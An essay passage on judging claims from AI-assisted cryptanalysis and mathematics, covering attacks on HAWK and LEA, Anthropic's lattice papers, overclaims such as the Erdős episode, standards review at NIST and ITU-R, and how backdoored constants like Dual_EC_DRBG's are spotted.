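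Some schemes have been tested by far more people, and more skilled ones, than others. AES has been a standard since 2001, and Cryptography Engineering notes that it has withstood scrutiny that includes substantial non-public testing by the NSA. By contrast, the blog argues that too few people have worked on the hard problems behind public-key cryptography for anyone to be certain that no better attacks exist. It applies this argument even to RSA, one of the oldest public-key systems, and more strongly to newer schemes based on lattices or error-correcting codes.

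Weakened versions of a cipher serve as calibration problems for attackers' methods. An attack on seven of AES's ten rounds shows that the people who failed against all ten had methods that work on something close to the full cipher. If nobody has broken even a weakened version of a new cipher, the cipher may be strong, or nobody competent may have tried.

These calibration results can also be misleading. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes preliminary work on LEA, a 24-round cipher that is an international standard for low-power devices. The best previous attack on 13 rounds needed about 2^98 pairs of messages. Claude Mythos Preview developed one that uses fewer than 2^30 messages and takes under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher is unaffected, and the company hasn't yet published the details, but the attack can be tested by running it on a random key.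 As a measure of how well 13 rounds resist attack, the old figure was too high by a factor of more than 2^60.

On the hash function SHA-1 and the stream cipher Salsa20, the same effort produced gains of less than a factor of ten. The small gains alone don't show whether earlier cryptanalysts studied these two designs more thoroughly or the model is worse at attacking them.

Variety in methods matters because many attempts with one method tend to fail for the same reason. If twenty teams all fail to improve the same attack on AES, that is weaker evidence that AES is secure than if a few teams fail with unrelated ideas. Similarly, repeated runs of the Python program could never have found the 120-word code. The history of a cipher should therefore include which methods people tried and how far each one got.

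On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released papers on a new quantum method for lattice problems, which underlie the encryption standard ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers examined the method. At the sizes the standards use, it would take far more computing power than the best earlier attacks, which are already impractical. This failed attack is better evidence of the standards' security than another year without a reported attack, because it includes a specific method and an estimate of the computing power it needs, but it doesn't rule out better methods that nobody has tried.

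The panel's advice reflects that gap. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*, the panel recommended continuing the move to the new standards but asked researchers to keep looking for attacks. It encouraged organizations to combine schemes based on different mathematical problems, so that an attacker would have to solve both, and to design their systems so that they can quickly replace a broken scheme.

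## Independent expert review

A proof checker can confirm a theorem and a program can compute a distance, but an expert still has to judge whether the announcement claims more than the theorem proves. The expert also judges whether the attacker or channel in the model resembles the real one, whether the record being beaten is still current, and whether the result is new.

### Correct but not new

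In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven others. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete "Embarrassing" Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough* that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that the model had found existing papers containing the solutions. On the site, "open" meant only that Bloom knew of no solution. Weil has since deleted the post.

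Checking the solutions line by line would not have exposed the mistake, because a correct solution can still be decades old. Finding forgotten papers is useful, however, and a reviewer can have a model search for earlier versions of a new design.

Another claim from 2025 is harder to judge. In May, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's method of 1969. (Additions don't count.) Readers soon pointed out that Shmuel Winograd's method of 1968 also needs 48, and that Abraham Waksman had reached 46 in 1970. Winograd's method uses the identity

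x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

Each of the 16 entries in the answer combines a row of four numbers with a column of four, so it needs two of the bracketed products, or 32 in all. The product x₁x₂ depends only on the row, so all four entries in that row can share it. The four rows and four columns each need two of these shared products, which adds 16 and brings the total to 48.

AlphaEvolve's method was still new, because Winograd's and Waksman's methods assume that the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Expanding the brackets gives y₂x₂ where the answer needs x₂y₂. These are equal for numbers but usually not for matrices, so the older two methods don't work when a large matrix is split into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks. Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's methods do, and they save multiplications again each time the blocks are split further. AlphaEvolve therefore set a record among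 methods that work on blocks, but for a single pair of 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers its method needs two more multiplications than Waksman's. A specialist reviewer would have asked for the first sentence of the claim to limit the record to methods that work on blocks. A keyword search could easily have missed the older work, since both papers have "inner product" in their titles instead of "matrix multiplication".

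### What makes a reviewer independent

Reviewers are independent to the extent that they don't share the designer's mistakes and motives. People who helped write a proof tend to read what they meant rather than what they wrote, and a reviewer who runs the designer's program inherits its bugs. If the designer and reviewer both take the previous record from the same outdated table, they will agree on a false claim of novelty.

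Incentives can bias a reviewer in either direction. Demis Hassabis, who called the Erdős episode "embarrassing", heads a competitor of OpenAI. Disclosure helps readers allow for such interests. For example, NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) states that Anthropic supports NPR financially. A verdict against the reviewer's own interest deserves extra weight, and the HAWK case below includes one.

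*On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) recommends having AI models from different vendors check each other because they have different training. That advice has limits, since the eleven models all missed the same 21 overclaims. Readers can also mistake a model's text for an outside opinion. Cryptography Engineering's *Summary of the HAWK attack* appears on a cryptographer's blog, but Claude wrote it, and a Claude model had found the attack. The blog discloses this in its first lines and warns of possible errors.

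Few reviewers are independent in every respect, so a review should state what the reviewer shared with the designer.

### Code tables, NIST and ITU-R

The maintainer of a code table usually reviews new codes. Typically, the maintainer reconstructs the code and verifies its parameters before listing it, as Markus Grassl did for the LinCodeEvolve codes. This is a good check of achievability and of the current record, but it depends on very few people and would miss a better code that was published and never submitted to the table.

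The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs public cryptography competitions. Submitters must provide a full specification with reasons for their design choices, reference software, test values, a security estimate and an account of known attacks. They also sign a declaration. In the HAWK statements that NIST (2023) published, each submitter declares that the scheme is their own original work or that of the joint submitters. A team might hesitate to sign this if a model designed the scheme.

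Anyone else can then attack the submitted designs. Liu (2025), in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, asked the public mailing list for errors in specifications and security proofs as well as attacks. NIST received 50 signature schemes in June 2023, accepted 40 as complete and kept 14 for the second round. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) lists the nine that remained after another 18 months.

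ITU-R, the radio branch of the United Nations' telecommunications agency, reviews the radio interfaces of mobile networks. For 5G, it published its minimum requirements and evaluation method in 2017, two years before the deadline for final submissions. One requirement was to deliver a 32-byte message within a millisecond with 99.999 percent probability. Proponents filled in standard templates and submitted their own evaluations. Registered independent groups then repeated the evaluations. They checked features such as bandwidth by inspection, latency by calculation, and capacity by simulation in prescribed settings.

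The first list, approved in 2021, contained two technologies from the industry partnership 3GPP and an Indian variant. A fourth technology, based on the DECT standard for cordless phones, joined the list in 2022 after further evaluation. The review was again only partly independent, since the American industry body ATIS belongs to 3GPP and also ran an evaluation group.

Neither ITU-R nor NIST certifies that a design is optimal. ITU-R tests whether candidates meet fixed requirements, so several can pass, and NIST compares only the schemes submitted to it.

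### HAWK

People designed HAWK, so its history tests the review process rather than an automated design system. The scheme uses a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The secret key is a set of short steps for moving around the grid, all at right angles to each other. The public key gives the lengths and angles of a scrambled set of steps for the same grid. Anyone who recovers a set of short, perpendicular steps from the public key can sign messages.

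Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key*, showed that an attacker who knew an extra symmetry of the grid could do this much faster. HAWK's grid consists of polynomials, such as a + bX + cX² + dX³ in a small example. Replacing X with −X flips the signs of b and d, so the polynomials that stay the same are those with b = d = 0. These form a grid with half as many dimensions, and the attacker can solve the smaller problem instead. They estimated that this would halve the number of bits of security. But the public key shows the grid in scrambled coordinates, which hide the symmetry, and they wrote that their work did not affect HAWK. Pulles presented HAWK at NIST's own conference that September (*Hawk*, 2025).

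NIST's report of May 2026 encouraged more analysis of the underlying problem but observed that earlier techniques "currently appear inapplicable" to HAWK's number system. Two months later, Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, published the missing step, which these Anthropic researchers had developed with Claude Mythos Preview. In scrambled coordinates, the symmetry is a 2 × 2 table of polynomials. It satisfies linear equations whose coefficients anyone can compute from the public key. The solutions of those equations form another lattice, and the symmetry is one of its shortest vectors. Finding it requires searches in about half as many dimensions as HAWK's designers had assumed:

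| Version | Search dimension, designers' estimate | Search dimension, new attack | Estimated cost before | Estimated cost now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211 | 129 | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 452 | 257 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 | 513 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

HAWK-256 is a practice target for attackers, and the computation needed to attack it is measured in different units from the logic gates used for HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024. Anthropic summarizes the attack as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. That is fairly accurate for the dimensions, but the exponent of the required computation falls by only 28 percent for HAWK-512 and 37 percent for HAWK-1024.

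Nobody can carry out an attack of 2^108 gates, let alone 2^182, but both versions of HAWK now fall short of the security categories they were designed for. HAWK-512 no longer reaches NIST's lowest category, which corresponds to about 2^143 gates, the cost of searching for an AES-128 key. HAWK-1024 was designed for the highest category, about 2^272, but now meets only the lowest two, since the third requires about 2^207. It could replace HAWK-512 in the lowest category, but its public key and signature together are about as large as those of ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of an existing standard, so it would offer almost none of the size advantage that had been HAWK's main attraction.

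Outsiders could confirm the result quickly because they could run the attack themselves. The published program recovers a HAWK-256 key in an expected three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, then signs a message that the reference software accepts. *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS*, a security vendor's newsletter, describes the exchange on NIST's mailing list (Qtonic Quantum Research Team, 2026). About five hours after the announcement on 28 July, an outside cryptographer replied that the result checked out, and at about 17 hours the HAWK team withdrew the scheme.

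The review actually took longer than that, because Anthropic had shown the team the attack in June. On 29 July The Hacker News found no independent run of the full key recovery, so the outside confirmation covered only the mathematics. The team confirmed that the attack roughly halves the size of the hardest step. I give the team's agreement more weight than a stranger's because the team had good reason to look for a flaw.

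HAWK had been public since 2022 and had survived two rounds at NIST before the attack was found, but reviewers had already supplied most of that attack. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), van Gent says that one modest step was missing, and the HAWK designer Léo Ducas says that three or four earlier attacks came very close. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week. The newsletter also mentions that another researcher had used GPT-5.6 to develop a weaker attack by a different route, and had drafted it on 17 July.

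Reviewers interpreted their own warning poorly. Fourteen months before the break, two experts had described the discovery that would halve HAWK's security, and nobody had shown that it was impossible. Someone judging a design should look for such conditional results and treat "does not affect the scheme" as a claim about what was known at the time of writing.

In June, Dao (2026) had also shown, in *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*, that three of the extra security properties claimed in HAWK's specification fail when the attacker can choose the public key. For certain degenerate keys, an all-zero signature is valid for almost any message, so it doesn't commit the signer to one. The specification had relied on published proofs that assumed, without saying so, that keys came from an honest generator. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary forgery, where the attacker faces someone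 else's key, but not for these properties.

### The lattice papers of November 2026

Reviewers faced a different problem with the quantum attack that Anthropic published on 30 November, because nobody can run it. The paper, one of four, concerns structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes schemes such as ML-KEM and ML-DSA efficient. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* cites Keegan Ryan, an engineer at Trail of Bits, who says such findings are hard to verify because the machines they target don't exist yet.

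The main judgement was about the difference between how fast an attack's number of steps grows and how many steps it takes at a given size. For example, an old attack might take 2^(n/4) steps and a new one 2^(30√n), where n is the size of the scheme (these formulas are invented for illustration). At n = 1,024, the old attack takes 2^256 steps and the new one takes 2^960. They are equal at n = 14,400, and beyond that the new attack is faster by a growing factor. The new attack is a real advance in theory, but it is useless against any scheme of size 1,024.

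The Cryptography Incident Review Group, the panel of 21 cryptographers mentioned earlier, reached a verdict of this type. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports the group's estimate that breaking today's standards this way would take at least a 302-digit number of quantum operations. NPR reported that it would take 2^1000 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Since 2^1000 has 302 digits, the two reports probably give the same figure with different units, so it is worth checking the panel's own statement before using the figure.

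The panel also expects improvements to the attack soon, and it asked NIST to standardize more varied schemes even if they are somewhat less efficient. Anthropic drew a similar lesson, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), which quotes the company as calling the result "a limited signal" that structured lattices could have weaknesses, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. The headline comes from a cryptocurrency executive who dismissed the whole release. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, called the research very significant but thought it unlikely to affect major cryptocurrencies. I find the panel's position more useful than the dismissal, since HAWK's efficiency also came from the structure the attack exploited.

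The papers came with Lean proofs, some of them written by AI, according to the Japanese news site Gigazine. Even if the proofs were flawless, the panel's review would still have been needed. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, notes that a verified proof doesn't necessarily establish the security implications that people attribute to it.

The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) reports that the panel's members serve in a personal capacity, though some have ties to the cryptocurrency industry. Anthropic had shown several of them the findings in advance. It first shared the findings privately on 16 November, two weeks before publication, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. Early access gave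 the reviewers time to work, but it also let rumours spread while the people who knew the facts couldn't correct them. Kobeissi afterwards asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle". Chris Peikert, a panel member, had already argued that AI companies should give academic cryptographers access to their best models and report failed attacks as well as successful ones.

### Hidden weaknesses

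A scheme can meet its specification and pass every test yet still contain a backdoor known to its designer. Reviewers therefore ask where each constant came from.

The usual precedent is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST published in 2006. It used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, and NIST did not explain in the standard how the second was chosen. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that someone who knew a certain relation between the points could predict the generator's output.

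The trick also works with small numbers. This example uses the constants 10 and 5 and arithmetic modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after division by 23. At each step the generator replaces its secret state s with 10^s, then outputs 5 raised to the new state. If the state is 4, the new state is 10^4 = 18 and the output is 5^18 = 6. The next state is 10^18 = 9 and the next output is 5^9 = 11.

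Whoever picked the constants knows that 10 = 5³, because 125 divided by 23 leaves remainder 10. On seeing the output 6, that person computes 6³ = 216, which leaves remainder 9. This is the generator's next state, and it determines every later output. The method works because 6 is 5^18, so cubing it gives (5³)^18, or 10^18. With numbers this small, anyone could find the exponent 3 by trial. On the real curve nobody can feasibly find the exponent, but a designer who starts with a secret exponent can easily produce a matching pair of points. The real generator drops 16 bits of each output, so the attacker must try about 65,000 guesses.

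In 2013, newspapers citing leaked documents reported that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST advised against using the generator and later removed it from the standard. Others could also use the flaw. In 2015, the networking company Juniper disclosed unauthorized code in its firewalls, and researchers found that someone had replaced one of the generator's constants with their own.

The usual protection is to derive constants by a public rule that leaves the designer no choice. The hash function SHA-256 takes its starting values from the fractional parts of the square roots of the first eight primes. Readers can check the start of the first value, which comes from √2. Its fractional part is 0.41421356…, and multiplying that by 16 gives about 6.627, so the first hexadecimal digit is 6. Multiplying the remaining 0.627 by 16 gives about 10.04, so the second digit is a, which stands for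 10. Both digits match the published value, which begins 6a.

A designer who derives constants from a rule can still influence them by choosing the rule. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues showed in 2014 that someone who knew of a secret weakness in one curve out of a million could try plausible-looking rules until one produced a weak curve. Unexplained constants can also have a good purpose. IBM's designers chose the lookup tables of DES, the predecessor of AES, to resist an attack that was not yet public, and people were suspicious of the tables for years.

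Constants in a machine-designed scheme often come from a search, but that doesn't explain why those values were chosen. The designer can publish the search program, its objective and its random seed so that others can rerun it and get the same constants. If the designing system is a language model whose output can't be reproduced, it is safer to replace the constants with values from a simple public rule and repeat the security analysis. If the scheme works only with the original values, reviewers need to know why. This is rarely a concern for codes for noisy channels, because an exact distance check covers every codeword, even if the generator matrix looks odd.

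### More claims than reviewers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and the company said that the results without them could contain errors. Two researchers spent nearly a month checking Anthropic's attack on seven-round AES before they trusted it. At that rate, checking 722 manuscripts would take about 120 person-years. Most will surely take less, and Lean can do much of the correctness checking, though proof checkers have the faults described earlier. But someone still has to read each statement and find out whether the result is new.

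Expert review was already stretched. Saarinen mentions 80-page conference papers with 50-page proof appendices that reviewers were not required to read. False claims also take up experts' time. Finding the error in a quantum attack on lattices that Yilei Chen announced in April 2024 took eight days, according to TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography*. In May 2026 two experts found fatal flaws in a paper that claimed to break four lattice schemes. One flaw, according to *A New Paper Claims to Break ML-KEM, Falcon, Hawk, and NTRU*, was that the quantity under attack in ML-KEM didn't depend on the secret key.

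Small experiments can make a claim easier to refute. On 25 June 2026, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) described an attack that would run in polynomial time if four unproved assumptions held. Saarinen used two AI models to build much of the attack in two days and tried it on miniature versions of HAWK. One step succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts in dimension 8 and in none of 51 in dimension 16. The failures in dimension 16 are weak evidence, because 51 attempts would all fail about 70 percent of the time even at the dimension 8 success rate. The stronger evidence was a quantity that determines the odds against success, which rose from 242 to 87,330 when the dimension doubled. By 30 June Nelson and colleagues had acknowledged that the fourth assumption was insufficient and that the attack seemed to need more than polynomial time.

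After the HAWK announcement, participants on NIST's mailing list argued that AI-assisted attacks should come with machine-checkable proofs or with working demonstrations on scaled-down targets. Saarinen expects conferences to start requiring such proofs when a proof is a paper's main contribution. For a claim of optimality, outsiders can do most of the checking themselves if the submission contains:

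- the claim in its full written form, with the date of any record it beats
- the design itself in a machine-readable file, such as a generator matrix or reference software with test values
- a certificate or formal proof for the converse, or a plain statement that there is none
- a version small enough to run or break on an ordinary computer
- the origin of every constant, with the programs and seeds that produced it
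- the databases, older terms and people consulted in the search for earlier work
- the searches and attacks that failed, with the methods and computing time used
- a note of which parts a model wrote and which of those a person has checked

The last item shows a reviewer where to start reading. A submission that contains only a long proof and a claim of optimality leaves all the work of checking to the reviewer, who may reasonably decline it.
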